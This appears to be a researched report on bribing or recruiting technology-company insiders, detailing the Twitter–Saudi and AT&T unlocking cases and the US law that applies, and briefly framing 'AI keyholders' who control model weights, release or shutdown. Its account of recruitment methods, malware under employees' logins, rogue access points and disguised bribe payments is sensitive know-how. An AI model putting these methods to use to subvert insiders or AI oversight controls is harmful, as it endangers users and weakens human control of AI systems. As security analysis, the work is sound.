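# Bribery and foreign-state recruitment of technology company employees for privileged access

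## What it means to buy an insider's access

Criminal groups and governments sometimes pay, persuade or pressure people who work for technology companies to use their work accounts on an outsider's behalf. The act can be very small. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes an amended civil complaint alleging that a support agent in Indore, India, photographed the account records of customers of Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, and sold the pictures for $200 each. The buyers allegedly used the details to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over their money. The agent's employer, the outsourcing firm TaskUs, says the allegations have no merit and that it found only two employees who stole customer data. For now, the $200 price is only the plaintiffs' claim.

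Most defences against intruders, such as passwords, login codes, company laptops and network filters, test whether a request comes from someone who belongs inside. A bribed support agent passes all of these tests because the account is genuine and opening customer records is part of the job. If the agent photographs the screen with a phone, nothing crosses the company's network, so a scanner that checks outgoing files won't detect it. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll*, an account of research by the security firm Intel 471, that criminals can use an employee's legitimate access to get round controls that would be hard to beat from outside.

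The employer therefore has to judge by behaviour, such as how many records an agent opens or whether the customer had called. But innocent work also produces odd patterns. Rex Booth, security chief at the software company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account once the credentials are legitimate.

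An insider is an employee or contractor whom an organisation has given access to its systems, premises or data. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US government's cyber-security agency, CISA, also includes former staff and people with inside knowledge. Both definitions cover contractors, because companies often give them the same access as their own staff. The agent in Indore, for example, worked for TaskUs rather than Coinbase.

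Privileged access is permission to see or change things that ordinary users and most staff cannot. Security engineers tend to use the term more narrowly. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *privileged user* as someone trusted with security functions that are closed to ordinary users, which in practice mostly means administrators. A support agent would often fall outside that definition but can still open a stranger's bank details, so rank is a poor guide to what an employee's login is worth to a buyer.

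### Information, a single action, lasting access

A buyer can get three different things from an insider, and their prices do not compare directly.

The simplest thing to buy from an insider is information, which the insider looks up and passes on. The original stays where it was, so nobody at the company misses it, and the harm occurs later and elsewhere, when someone uses the data. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the U.S. Department of Justice accused two Twitter employees of giving Saudi officials non-public information about users, including dissidents and critics.

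Sometimes the buyer pays an insider to do something that looking up information could not achieve, such as resetting an account, approving a payment or sending a shipment to another address. Staff at phone companies are commonly asked to perform a SIM swap, which moves a victim's number to a SIM card the attacker controls so that the attacker receives the victim's login codes. Because these actions change something, they usually leave a log entry under the insider's name, and the victim usually notices sooner or later.

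A buyer can also pay for lasting access rather than a single action. The insider installs software or hands over credentials, and the buyer can then act without asking again. In the AT&T phone-unlocking scheme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*, Muhammad Fahd first bribed call-centre employees to unlock phones with their own logins, and later had them install malware that let him unlock phones from Pakistan. One such bribe can cover thousands of actions, and sacking the employee does not by itself remove the software.

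The three also build on one another. AT&T employees gave Fahd confidential details of the company's systems, and his developer used those details to tailor the malware to AT&T's computers. Still, a figure like $200 a picture is the price of one lookup and gives little idea of what the same agent would have charged to install a program.

### Bribes, recruitment by a state, and planted employees

A bribe is a payment for a breach of duty. The Louisiana statute at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Perrin v. United States* (1979) defines bribery in private business as giving, or merely offering, an employee anything of value without the employer's knowledge and consent, in order to influence what the employee does in the employer's affairs.

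*Perrin* also shows that people were buying data from insiders well before companies kept it all online. In June 1975 a man named Duffy LaFont pressed Roger Willis, who analysed seismic data for a Louisiana exploration company, to steal confidential survey results. LaFont promised him a percentage of the profits of a corporation set up to exploit them. Willis handed over material, but a recruited insider can also become a witness against the recruiter. After meeting the rest of the group in late July, Willis went to the FBI and agreed to let it record their conversations, which filled 47 tapes.

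A bribe can be a single brief transaction, while recruitment by a state is a continuing relationship in which officials, or an intermediary who carries their requests and money, direct the insider over months or years. The relationship may rest on money, loyalty, family or fear. Intelligence officers summarize the usual motives with the mnemonic MICE, for money, ideology, compromise and ego. Petkus reports that the term has been attributed to the Soviet KGB, though its origin is uncertain, and that some versions add coercion and thrill-seeking. He also warns that motives mix. Many agents take money but act mainly out of anger at a system that has hurt their pride.

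The best public figures on motives and recruitment come from *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study of 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, written for the US Defense Department. Among the 67 who began in 1990 or later, money was a motive for 28%, down from 45% among those who began in the 1980s. Divided loyalties were the second most common motive, at 22%. Foreign intelligence services and other recruiters brought in 40% of the 67, and the rest volunteered. Four in ten of those recruited came in through family or friends.

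Sixty-eight percent of the group received no payment. Some of them were arrested early, since the authorities stopped a quarter of the group before they had passed anything on. That still leaves at least four in ten who delivered information and got no money for it. The numbers are small, cover only people whose cases became public, and come mostly from people who worked for the government, so they apply only loosely to a software company. Still, they make it risky to treat a state's payment to an insider as the full price of that person's help. If family or conviction also motivated the insider, the same sum might not buy a colleague's help.

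Buyers can also get their own person hired instead of persuading an existing employee. Pogorelec describes criminals looking for people willing to apply for jobs at chosen companies and misuse their privileges once hired. The buyer has to get a candidate through hiring and wait for useful access, but doesn't have to approach a stranger who might report it, and the target company pays the person's wages.

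### How US law charges it

Correa Gaviria and Gursoy point out in *Confronting Percoco and Full Play* that the United States has no general federal crime of bribing a private employee. The reason is partly historical. The Supreme Court explained in *Perrin* that early English common law punished only the bribing of judges, and that by the nineteenth century the crime covered bribing any public official. England made it a crime to bribe private agents and employees in 1906. Congress wrote narrower rules for particular trades, including one for television game-show contestants, and left the rest to the states. By 1961, 14 states had general commercial-bribery laws and another 28 had laws for particular fields such as sport, banking or the telegraph.

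A private employee who takes a bribe wrongs the employer, who can waive that wrong, whereas no supervisor can waive the wrong an official does to the public by taking one. New York's law, which Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2025* (2025) quotes, applies only where the benefit comes "without the consent" of the employer, so a payment that the company knows about and accepts is no crime under it.

Federal prosecutors therefore rely on other laws, such as the Travel Act of 1961, which makes it a federal offence to use interstate travel or communications to promote bribery that state law forbids. *Perrin* settled that this includes bribes to private employees. The link to another state can be slight. In *Perrin*, it was some phone calls to a firm in Texas and the maps that the firm sent back by bus.

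Wire fraud is the more common charge in the technology cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Bribery, Kickbacks, and Self-Dealing* (2019) lists four elements of the offence: a scheme involving a material deception, a foreseeable use of electronic communications to further it, an intent to defraud, and the victim's potential loss of money, property or "honest services". The scheme need not succeed. Property includes confidential business information, which covers much of what insiders sell. Under honest-services fraud, the loss can be the employee's loyalty, even if the employer loses no money. In 2010 the Supreme Court limited honest-services fraud to bribes and kickbacks paid in breach of a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty of loyalty. A paid insider's conduct still clearly qualifies, at least when both employee and employer are American.

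Technology companies send a lot of support work abroad, where it is unsettled whether honest-services fraud law covers bribed employees of foreign companies. In the test case, which concerned bribes to football officials for broadcasting rights, a trial judge threw out the honest-services convictions in 2023, ruling that the law did not cover a foreign employee's duty to a foreign employer. WilmerHale's *Second Circuit Decision Clarifies Scope of Honest Services Wire Fraud Statute* (2025) reported the appeal court's unanimous decision to reinstate them. According to Bloomberg Law's *FIFA Bribery, Money Laundering Ruling Vacated by Supreme Court* (2026), the Supreme Court vacated that decision in January 2026, about a month after the Solicitor General had reportedly moved to have the verdicts overturned. Prosecutors can still argue that the buyer who bribed an overseas agent was after property,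 because that argument does not depend on who employed the agent.

When the buyer is a foreign government, prosecutors may have a further charge available. *Agents of foreign governments*, section 951 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, punishes anyone other than a diplomat who acts in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. It defines an agent as someone who agrees to operate in the country under the direction or control of a foreign government or official. Most ordinary legal business is exempt. The offense doesn't have to involve payment or a secret, so the law can cover people recruited through loyalty or family ties. But it does require conduct inside the United States, so it would not cover a contractor who worked entirely from overseas.

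Prosecutors can combine foreign-agent and fraud charges. In the Twitter case, *USA v. Abouammo* (2024), the appeal court affirmed convictions for acting as an unregistered agent and for wire and honest-services fraud. Each fraud count carried a maximum sentence of 20 years, compared with ten for the agent charge, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

Computer misuse charges fit bribed insiders less well than most people would expect. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who get into a computer without authorisation, or who use permitted access to reach parts of it that are closed to them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who looked up a licence plate for money had not broken that law, because his job entitled him to use the database. A support agent who photographs records they are allowed to open is in much the same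 position, unlike an employee who plants malware or uses a colleague's password.

Theft of trade secrets covers information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The penalties are higher if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government, an offence called economic espionage. Source code or a chip design fits the definition of a trade secret far more easily than one customer's phone number, so prosecutors tend to bring trade secret charges when someone steals a company's own technology.

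### AI keyholders

An AI keyholder is a person who controls a credential, an approval or a share of a key needed to copy, change, release, correct or shut down an AI system. Examples include an engineer whose login can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a manager who must approve the model's release. How little have buyers paid to recruit trusted people so far, and does that price apply to keyholders?

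## How Saudi officials recruited two Twitter employees

Between December 2014 and November 2015, two Twitter employees looked up private details of people who had criticised the Saudi royal family. The same royal aide had befriended both employees. Ahmad Abouammo, who looked after prominent users in the Middle East, received a luxury watch and three transfers of $100,000, yet he accessed only a few accounts. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, allegedly accessed more than 6,000, and the FBI described no payment to him in its summary of the case.

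A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, so a court has tested most of the story about him. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia in December 2015, and the claims against him and the alleged intermediary, Ahmed Almutairi, remain accusations. FBI agent Letitia Wu set them out under oath in *Criminal Complaint* (2019). For the evidence from Abouammo's trial, this section relies mainly on the appeal court's 2024 opinion and the trial judge's 2022 order, both in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026).

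### From a routine request to a gold watch

Twitter hired Abouammo in November 2013 as its media partnerships manager for the Middle East and North Africa. He helped celebrities, journalists and officials use the site and passed their requests to the right team. Half of Twitter's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia, so good relations with powerful Saudis were part of the job.

In April 2014 a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked Twitter to verify a Saudi news personality's account, which would publicly mark it as genuine. Twitter gave the task to Abouammo, who invited the firm to send him any other requests concerning the Saudi government. A month later a US-Saudi business council asked him to arrange an office tour for Saudi entrepreneurs. The visitors on 13 June included Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, who has since become the country's de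 facto ruler. Binasaker emailed the same day about verifying the prince's account. Abouammo gave him his personal phone number and Skype address, and within days Binasaker had called him and sent photographs from the visit.

Nothing in these exchanges required Abouammo to break a rule. Wu alleges that Binasaker was cultivating Twitter's staff to get private data that the kingdom could not obtain elsewhere. That may have been the plan from the start, but the early emails would look much the same if Binasaker had only been managing a prince's image online.

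Almutairi ran a Saudi social media marketing company that worked for Binasaker's charity, and he had come to San Francisco on a student visa to learn English. That November, he emailed Abouammo to ask for an "urgent meeting", introduced himself as an adviser to a senior member of the royal family, and met him outside Twitter's office on the 20th. Around the same time, Abouammo was arranging to see Binasaker in London, where Twitter was holding a media conference.

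On 5 December, Binasaker travelled from Paris for the day and gave Abouammo a gold and ceramic Hublot watch. The two discussed @mujtahidd, an account with more than a million followers. Its unnamed author accused the royal family of corruption and incompetence. Twitter's policy required staff to report and return any gift worth more than $100. By the end of the month, Abouammo was trying to sell the watch.

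Abouammo's lawyers later argued that lavish presents were normal in Saudi culture. They pointed out that Binasaker's charity had given $20,000 to a woman at the business council, and that a Twitter executive visiting Saudi Arabia had accepted camel rides and a long meal. The trial judge, Edward Chen, found the comparison weak because the woman had received her money when she became a US citizen, and camel rides were not comparable to $200,000 sent through a foreign bank. Abouammo had also told the FBI that Saudis gave extravagant gifts but expected something in return.

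That remark mattered because honest-services fraud by bribery requires an exchange. The parties don't have to state the bargain aloud, so a recruiter can pay a bribe without ever naming a price. As Chen explained, a jury can find an exchange in a series of gifts to one side and favours to the other.

### The critics' accounts and the bank in Beirut

A week after the London meeting, Abouammo looked up the @mujtahidd account in Profile Viewer, an internal tool that showed a user's email address, phone number and IP address, which identifies an internet connection and can help to locate someone. He returned to the account on six more days, the last on 24 February 2015. Between the first and last of these visits, Binasaker emailed him a dossier accusing the account's author of breaking Saudi law and wrote, "as we discussed in london".

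Abouammo's favour to Binasaker involving the other critical account, @HSANATT, closely resembled his ordinary work. Binasaker complained to Twitter that the account's owner was impersonating a Saudi official. Abouammo's job included helping with such complaints, and Twitter had given managers like him Profile Viewer partly for that purpose. But he looked up the owner's email address on 7 February, after Twitter had already suspended the account and two days after Binasaker had sent him a report on it marked "Urgent Report - Secret and private".

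Abouammo told the FBI that Binasaker had repeatedly asked him to open @mujtahidd and that he had done so, but he denied handing over private data. His lawyers added that Profile Viewer displayed contact details whenever an employee opened a profile, so the logs could not prove that he had read them. Abouammo and Binasaker communicated on WhatsApp, and investigators never recovered those messages. Chen acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of a handover, but he found a good deal of circumstantial evidence in the emails, the look-ups that followed them, the frequent calls and the money. The jury was entitled to infer from this evidence that Abouammo had handed over the data, and the inference is fairly strong, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. United States* (2026) describes the handover as plain fact.

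On 3 February 2015, a relative opened an account at Bank Audi in Beirut in the name of Abouammo's father. Binasaker wired $100,000 to it about ten days later. By then, Abouammo had accessed @mujtahidd on five of the seven days. Abouammo flew to Lebanon that month, withdrew about $15,000 in cash, and sent himself a little under $10,000 labelled "family fund". In March he made another transfer of about the same size and wrote to Binasaker, "proactive and reactively we will delete evil my brother". Binasaker answered with a thumbs-up.

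Prosecutors argued in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2022) that the Beirut account existed only to hide who was paying. Its only deposits were two wires from Binasaker, who later sent money directly to the United States. Chen thought the jury could reasonably agree, and noted that the small instalments and the label also helped disguise the source.

### Payments after he left

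Abouammo resigned on 22 May 2015 and moved to Seattle for another job. He later told the FBI that "mounting pressure" from Saudi contacts was one of his reasons, and that Binasaker had been unhappy about his resignation.

Binasaker nevertheless wired a second $100,000 to Beirut in July and apologised for the delay. Abouammo replied, "Need anything from Twitter?" The jury considered six fraud counts and convicted Abouammo only on the one tied to this exchange. The apology suggests that both men thought the money was owed, and Chen reasoned that the messages may have persuaded jurors that the earlier transfers were corrupt too.

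After leaving Twitter, Abouammo no longer had a login, but he still knew whom to ask there. Over the following months he pressed the company to verify accounts belonging to Saudi Arabia's housing minister, education minister and ambassador to Iraq. He told one former colleague that he was asking for "King Salman's team". In January 2016 Binasaker sent a third $100,000 payment, this time directly to the US account of Abouammo's new consulting company.

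The published totals differ because they leave out different things. Prosecutors counted the first two wires and the watch, which they valued at Abouammo's asking price of $42,000, for a total of $242,000. The Supreme Court's figure of $300,000 covers all three wires but not the watch. At that price for the watch, it and the three wires total $342,000, but the watch may have been worth less. A consignment shop offered to sell it for $20,000, and Abouammo said in one online exchange that he would take no less than $25,000. He told the FBI that it was worth about $500.

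It is less certain how much of this paid for access to Twitter's data. The Supreme Court describes all three wires as payment for information, but its decision did not depend on the amount. Prosecutors left out the third wire when calculating what Abouammo gained from his position at Twitter. Excluding it seems right, because the money arrived eight months after he lost his login, while he was doing other favours for Saudi officials. Without that wire, he gained $242,000 from his position. Prosecutors put his pay at $180,000 a year including stock options, so this was about sixteen months' pay.

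### An engineer with wider access

When FBI agents came to his house, Abouammo said he felt bad about introducing Ali Alzabarah to Saudi officials, and named Binasaker in particular. Alzabarah was a Saudi citizen who had come to the United States in 2005 on a Saudi scholarship. At Twitter he was a site reliability engineer who helped keep the service running, and he could see more user data than Abouammo could.

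Alzabarah was hoping to find work in Saudi Arabia, so the introduction may have been innocent. Chen upheld the verdict that Abouammo had conspired with Alzabarah and Almutairi, but called it "somewhat of a close call".

According to Wu, Almutairi approached Alzabarah. He phoned him on 16 February 2015, received his CV three days later and took him to dinner. He then posted a photograph of the two of them online and remarked that Alzabarah was the only Saudi working at Twitter. On 13 May Alzabarah texted his wife that he was flying to Washington at the request of the prince's private office. He wrote that Almutairi had told people there "everything about me" and that they wanted to meet him.

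Binasaker had just arrived in Washington with an official Saudi delegation. Alzabarah landed the next morning and took a cab to a house in Fairfax, Virginia, that a Saudi interior ministry employee was renting. He flew home that evening after less than twelve hours in the area. Wu reconstructed the visit from phone, taxi and airline records, which do not show what anyone asked of Alzabarah or offered him.

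A week later, on 21 May, Alzabarah accessed the @mujtahidd account. Abouammo resigned the following day. Binasaker still wanted information about his critics. Prosecutors say that in April he had a list of eight dissidents whose personal details the kingdom wanted. If Wu's account is right, Abouammo had helped Binasaker find a second insider, Alzabarah, before resigning.

### More than 6,000 accounts

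Wu counts more than 6,000 users whose data Alzabarah opened between 21 May and 18 November 2015. Alzabarah opened the data of about 5,500 on 14 June, possibly by running bulk searches of Twitter's databases. Binasaker spoke to him for seven minutes that afternoon. The remaining look-ups, several hundred over six months, are better evidence of what the Saudis wanted, because many match particular calls and requests.

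At least 33 of the usernames also appeared in emergency requests from Saudi law enforcement. US law allows a company to give user data to a government voluntarily if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Some of these requests may have had a genuine security purpose. One account that Alzabarah accessed on 29 May had carried pictures of an improvised bomb. He accessed that account before and after two calls to Binasaker that morning, and accessed a second account a minute after Binasaker called him back. Saudi Arabia submitted emergency requests for both accounts later that day, and Twitter granted them.

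An insider was useful even if the official route worked, partly because Alzabarah could see more. Twitter's standard reply to an emergency request included account details and 48 hours of IP addresses, while he could see the user's browser, the device and a log of everything the user had done on the site. He could also check an account again whenever he liked, without anyone claiming an emergency. Saudi Arabia made no emergency request about @mujtahidd between May and October 2015, yet Alzabarah opened that account on at least nine separate days.

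The best evidence that information reached Binasaker comes from 6 June. That afternoon, Alzabarah accessed four users' accounts within half an hour. About five hours later, Binasaker saved a note about the same four users in his own email account. The note recorded a login one of them had made earlier that day. Twitter could not have supplied this in its answer to the Saudi request about that user, because it had sent that answer a day and a half earlier. For two others, Twitter had no record of any emergency request. The note also described one user as a "professional" who encrypted his connection, and recorded the one time he had signed in without encryption.

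Investigators found no evidence this direct against Abouammo. The note covers only four users, so it does not show that Binasaker received the data of all 6,000.

### What Alzabarah hoped to get

With a court order, the FBI obtained notes that Alzabarah kept on his phone account. In one that he last edited on 7 June 2015, he asked Binasaker's advice about rewards a Saudi ministry had announced. "Do you think it applies to us?" he wrote. A few days earlier, a US news outlet had reported that Saudi Arabia was offering $1.9 million for information that would prevent terrorist attacks. Wu took the note to mean that Alzabarah wanted some of that money for the data he had supplied.

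He spent about a month in Saudi Arabia that summer, on leave that Twitter had approved, and kept accessing accounts from there. In a longer note on 18 July, he complained, "We served them and they didn't give us any credit at all". He insisted that the issue was "not purely financial". He wanted a permanent position that would secure his family's future, a place in Binasaker's charity and training in leadership. He had also expected help with a problem of his father's that he thought a single phone call could solve.

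By November he sounded happier. After a promotion at Twitter, he drafted a message thanking Binasaker for his support and saying he was prouder of their work together than of the new job. He promised not to announce the promotion on Twitter without permission.

The notes show what Alzabarah wanted, but not what anyone had promised him. Wu describes no payment to him, and although prosecutors later wrote that Saudi officials had bribed both men, they gave no figure for Alzabarah. He did receive a job. Within a month of returning to Saudi Arabia, he was using an email address at Binasaker's charity and working on a team that, according to Wu, monitored and manipulated social media for the kingdom. The charity still employed him in 2022.

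The documented cash went to Abouammo, who accessed few user accounts. Money may have mattered more in recruiting him because he was a naturalised US citizen over whom, prosecutors said, Saudi Arabia had no apparent hold. Alzabarah had a father, a career and ambitions in Saudi Arabia, and the recruiter worked for people who could help with all three. Those benefits were valuable but would not appear on a bank statement, and another engineer with the same access might not have wanted them.

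### Discovery and flight

According to a *New York Times* report recounted by the appeal court, Twitter received a warning in late 2015 that Saudi operatives had groomed Alzabarah. Twitter already had the evidence in a log that recorded each use of Profile Viewer, which a security manager later searched for both men's activity. But the company seems to have acted because of the warning rather than the log.

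Managers confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015. He admitted accessing accounts without permission and said he had done it out of curiosity. He also said he was worried about his job and the work visa Twitter had sponsored. The company put him on leave, took his laptop and escorted him out of the building at about half past four.

Alzabarah called Almutairi from the car a minute later. That evening, FBI agents watched an associate pick him up outside his home and drive him around the neighbourhood. Someone used the associate's phone to call Binasaker's several times, and Binasaker spoke to the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles. Shortly after midnight, the consul general called Alzabarah. By seven in the morning, Alzabarah was on a plane with his wife and daughter, travelling to Saudi Arabia via Los Angeles, and he emailed his resignation during the flight. The escape took less than fifteen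 hours to arrange, and if Wu's reading of the phone records is correct, a diplomat helped.

Abouammo stayed in Seattle for almost three more years before agents visited him. In October 2018 the FBI learned that the *New York Times* was about to reveal the investigation, and flew two agents up from California on the night of 19 October. They found him in his driveway the next day, when the article appeared. He described the Hublot watch as "plasticky" and said Binasaker had paid him only $100,000, for consulting. He showed the agents a message with a wire receipt, then deleted it from his phone.

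The agents asked for paperwork. Abouammo said he had an invoice on his computer and went upstairs while they waited. About half an hour later he emailed them an invoice for a year of social media consulting. The file's metadata showed that he had created it during that half hour. The invoice also listed his current address, although it was supposedly for work in 2015 and 2016 and the house was not built until 2017.

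### What happened to the dissidents

Abdulrahman Al Sadhan, a Red Cross worker in Saudi Arabia who posted satire about the government on Twitter, suffered the worst harm that the courts heard about. His sister testified at Abouammo's sentencing that he had been held in solitary confinement because of his account, and that his captors had tortured him with beatings and electric shocks. The appeal court wrote in 2024 that he had been hospitalized with life-threatening injuries and had since disappeared.

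Al Sadhan was on Binasaker's list of April 2015, and prosecutors called him a victim of the conspiracy. The Saudi authorities arrested him in March 2018, more than two years after Alzabarah lost his access. His place on the list does not show whether the police identified him through Twitter's data or in some other way.

The timing of Alzabarah's access to @mujtahidd is also suspicious. He accessed the account on 27 and 28 September 2015, and on the 28th there were reports that someone had hacked it. Twitter concluded that someone probably had. An email address and phone number would help a hacker break in, but Wu does not claim to have traced the attack to Alzabarah or Binasaker. She also records two look-ups of a well-known Saudi critic with asylum in Canada, but does not describe any consequence for him.

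To get a longer sentence, prosecutors had to show only that Abouammo had consciously or recklessly created a risk of death or serious injury, not that the look-ups had harmed anyone. There is better evidence for this than for actual harm. In September 2014 colleagues sent him a news article about @mujtahidd reporting that Saudi Arabia had imprisoned other social media activists, and he replied that he was of course aware of the account. In January 2015, while he was repeatedly opening the account, a colleague shared a report about Raif Badawi, a blogger whom a Saudi court had sentenced to ten years in prison and 1,000 lashes.

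### The verdict and the appeals

On 9 August 2022 the jury found Abouammo guilty on six counts: acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, conspiracy, one count of fraud, two of money laundering, and falsifying a record. It acquitted him on the five other fraud counts. Prosecutors asked for 87 months in prison. In December Judge Chen sentenced him to 42 months on each count, to be served at the same time, and ordered him to forfeit $242,000.

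Abouammo's main argument against the agent conviction was that Binasaker held no government post. Binasaker ran a charity that UNESCO recognised as a non-governmental organisation. The appeal court ruled that Binasaker's title did not matter, because the evidence showed that Abouammo had agreed to work under the direction of the Saudi government itself. The court said that Binasaker was the prince's right-hand man and that "he was acting for the Kingdom, and Abouammo knew this". The judges added that even under a narrow definition of an official, the jury could rely on Binasaker's visa application of May 2015, in which he named the royal court as his employer.

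That court upheld all the convictions on 4 December 2024. In a separate ruling the same day, it threw out the sentences because it rejected using the bribe to measure Twitter's loss. The U.S. Department of Justice scheduled a resentencing hearing for 26 June 2025, but its case page lists no new sentence.

Abouammo then asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide a narrower question, whether he could be tried by a jury in San Francisco for forging an invoice in Seattle. On 11 June 2026 the court ruled unanimously that he could not. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the offence consists of falsifying a document with intent to obstruct an investigation, and that it was complete once Abouammo had made the invoice at home, even though the agents he hoped to mislead worked in California. The justices reversed the appeal court's judgment on that point and sent the case back, but did not disturb the finding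 that he had acted as an agent of Saudi Arabia.

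## Paying call-centre staff to unlock phones, then to install malware

Between 2012 and 2017, Muhammad Fahd, who lived in Karachi, bribed employees at AT&T's call centre in Bothell, Washington, near Seattle. He wanted phones released from AT&T's network before their owners had finished paying for them. By AT&T's count, his group unlocked 1,900,033 phones.

Fahd pleaded guilty in 2020 to conspiring to commit wire fraud, so the outline of the scheme is not in dispute. Many of the dates and individual payments come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* (2018), and his plea to one of its 14 counts did not prove every date and payment. AT&T's 2015 lawsuit against three former employees and an unlocking website also consists of allegations.

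### Why an unlocked phone was worth money

The best phones cost more than $500, so AT&T sold phones at a discount or on interest-free instalments, and tied buyers to long service contracts. Software on each phone stopped it from working on other networks. AT&T would unlock a phone once the customer had met certain conditions, such as finishing the contract or paying off the instalments.

Many people did not want to wait to unlock their phones, because an unlocked phone let them switch to a cheaper carrier, use a local SIM card abroad or get a better price when they sold it. GeekWire reported in 2015 that a website called Swift Unlocks charged $10 to $50 to unlock an AT&T phone. The site told customers that the service was legal, so many of them may not have known that it relied on bribed employees.

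Customers had to ask AT&T to unlock their phones, but call-centre employees could submit unlock requests themselves. They used programs that worked only inside AT&T's protected network and required the right login. Employees were supposed to submit requests for eligible customers, but in 2012 the system evidently accepted requests for phones that did not qualify.

### The employee who recruited colleagues

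In June or July 2012, Fahd contacted an AT&T employee on Facebook under the alias "Frank Zhang." He offered the employee large sums to unlock phones secretly and asked for help recruiting others, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Some early recruits also earned money by identifying colleagues who might take a bribe, according to the department's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* (2019).

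Fahd needed several people because he wanted "someone to be always available", according to Seattle prosecutors quoted in Dawn. A bribed employee was better placed to find them than a stranger in Karachi, because the employee would know which colleagues were short of money or fed up with the job, and could sound them out in person. But each approach gave one more person the chance to report Fahd.

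AT&T alleged in its lawsuit that Marc Sapatin, a support specialist, told a colleague she only had to click a link that someone else would provide. A program would then run invisibly on her computer, and she would receive $2,000 every two weeks. He allegedly said that many people across the country were already involved, at AT&T and at other carriers. She may well have reported the offer, since AT&T knew its terms in some detail. The company also believed that another of the three defendants had taken a job at AT&T just to join the scheme.

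Fahd may have used pressure as well as money to keep people in the scheme. When the court sentenced him, acting US attorney Tessa Gorman accused him of intimidation and bribery, and said he had "persuaded and pressured young people" into crime.

To hide the arrangement, Fahd told his recruits to talk to him on prepaid phones and through anonymous email accounts. He also told them to set up shell companies with business bank accounts and write a false invoice for every deposit, so that the bribes looked like payment for real services. They were meant to prepare these invoices in advance, unlike Abouammo, who forged his while FBI agents waited downstairs. Some of the money arrived through Western Union or in cash, and Fahd's partner Ghulam Jiwani allegedly flew in from Pakistan to deliver the cash.

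### From single unlocks to malware

At first, companies that sold unlocking to the public sent Fahd and Jiwani lists of IMEI numbers, which identify individual handsets. Some lists contained thousands. The two men passed the numbers to the AT&T employees, who submitted the unlock requests at work and reported which had succeeded. Jiwani then forwarded the results and collected payment. An employee had to submit each request, so Fahd could sell only as many unlocks as his recruits could process.

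In the spring of 2013 AT&T introduced a new system that made it harder for the bribed employees to unlock phones, so Fahd hired a software developer. The employees first installed a program that gathered information about AT&T's systems, including the logins of other staff. The developer used this information to write a second program, which was controlled from a computer outside AT&T and submitted unlock requests automatically under real employees' logins. The insiders tested several versions for Fahd before it worked properly.

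The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that two employees installed malware in April 2013 and that each received an $11,000 bank transfer on April 15. If the transfers paid for installing the malware, Fahd was now paying for lasting access instead of single unlocks. Once the unlocking program was running, the employee didn't have to do any more work to unlock additional phones.

Even with the malware, Fahd still needed the insiders. He told them to run the unlocking program while they were at work, so he depended on their keeping their jobs and staying quiet. This probably explains why the colleague whom Sapatin allegedly approached was offered a regular payment, even though she would have done almost all of her work with the first click.

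### How AT&T noticed

The owner of an unlocked phone, unlike the victim of a SIM swap, usually wanted the change and had no reason to complain, so AT&T had to find the problem in its own records. Weiss (2015), in *AT&T Sues 3 Former Workers for Alleged Mobile Phone Unlocking Scheme*, quotes the company's account of how it did so. Around 26 September 2013, its asset-protection team noticed a surge in unlock requests. Torch, the program staff used to unlock phones, tied each request to an employee's login, and two employees accounted for a disproportionate number. Their requests arrived within milliseconds of one another, faster than anyone could have entered them by hand.

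AT&T discovered the malware in about October, roughly six months after the first installation. Twitter had kept a similar log of its employees' activity but seems to have acted only after a warning from outside. AT&T's log was more useful because automation had made Fahd's scheme large and easy to notice. An employee who unlocked a few ineligible phones during a normal day's work would have been much harder to detect.

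Several insiders left AT&T after its investigators approached them. The Associated Press' *Bothell workers helped Pakistani in $200 million phone fraud* reports that the company fired two.

### New insiders and a router from Dubai

Fahd was still in Pakistan, and he still had his customers and a good knowledge of AT&T's systems. Prosecutors say he recruited new employees at the company from November 2014. This time his group gave them hardware to plug in, including wireless access points, which allowed access to AT&T's internal network from outside. Current and former insiders tested the devices first.

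The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that on 12 November 2014 Fahd sent Jiwani a WhatsApp message telling him to pay $4,000 to a man who had installed malware in 2013 and $1,000 to a newer recruit. Western Union transfers of $4,052 and $948 followed the next day. Later that month Fahd sent the first man a router by FedEx from Dubai, and the first man gave the newer recruit a router to connect to AT&T's network. In January 2015 the newer recruit emailed Fahd photographs of a work computer screen. Jiwani flew to Houston in February to deliver another bribe for the newer recruit, and in August the first man travelled from Seattle to Dubai to collect money from Fahd.

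The first man was a trusted contact for Fahd near the call centre who already knew the business and could pass equipment to a new recruit. He could have done this without a login of his own, just as Abouammo remained useful to Saudi officials after he left Twitter. AT&T had removed insiders, but the people who recruited and supplied them could continue.

AT&T's lawsuit in September 2015 did not stop the bribes either. According to prosecutors, they continued for another two years. AT&T named three former employees and the owner of Swift Unlocks in the suit, but not Fahd. It put the number of phones unlocked through the malware by October 2013 in the "hundreds of thousands". The group therefore unlocked at least 900,000 of the final total in other ways or after that date, so a large share probably came after AT&T first caught its employees.

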